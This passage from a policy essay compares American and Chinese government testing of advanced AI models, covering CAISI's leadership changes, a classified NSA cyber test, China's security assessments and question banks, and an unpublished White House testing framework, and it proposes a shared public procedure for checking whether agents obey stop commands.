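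The centre's leadership also keeps changing. One director lasted four days, the next resigned after three months, and an acting head has run it since. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that politics will affect its findings. A Chinese engineer who received an American test result could share that fear, especially since Kratsios has publicly accused Moonshot of copying an American model.

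The most sensitive American test is the National Security Agency's classified test of cyber abilities, which officials are building under an executive order of June 2026. The agency's director decides which models cross the threshold, and the government then asks the developer for access up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which argues for independent assessors, objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Beijing couldn't check the results either, and would have no reason to accept them from an agency it accuses of hacking China's time service.

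Chinese regulators have more power over releases but have concentrated on different risks. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A technical document issued in February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. Many of the questions concern politically forbidden content, and American officials wouldn't regard the answers as safety results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology does work closer to CAISI's. It organised voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies have signed, according to a notice cited by Bucknall and colleagues.

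The technical staff of CAISSI and the academy could try out a common procedure, but Bessent would first need something he is allowed to share. On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary framework for testing advanced models was final, but it did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The classified cyber test will have to stay out of the exchange, but a public procedure for checking whether agents obey a stop command would not depend on it. The Americans could publish such a procedure for their own laboratories before offering it to Beijing.
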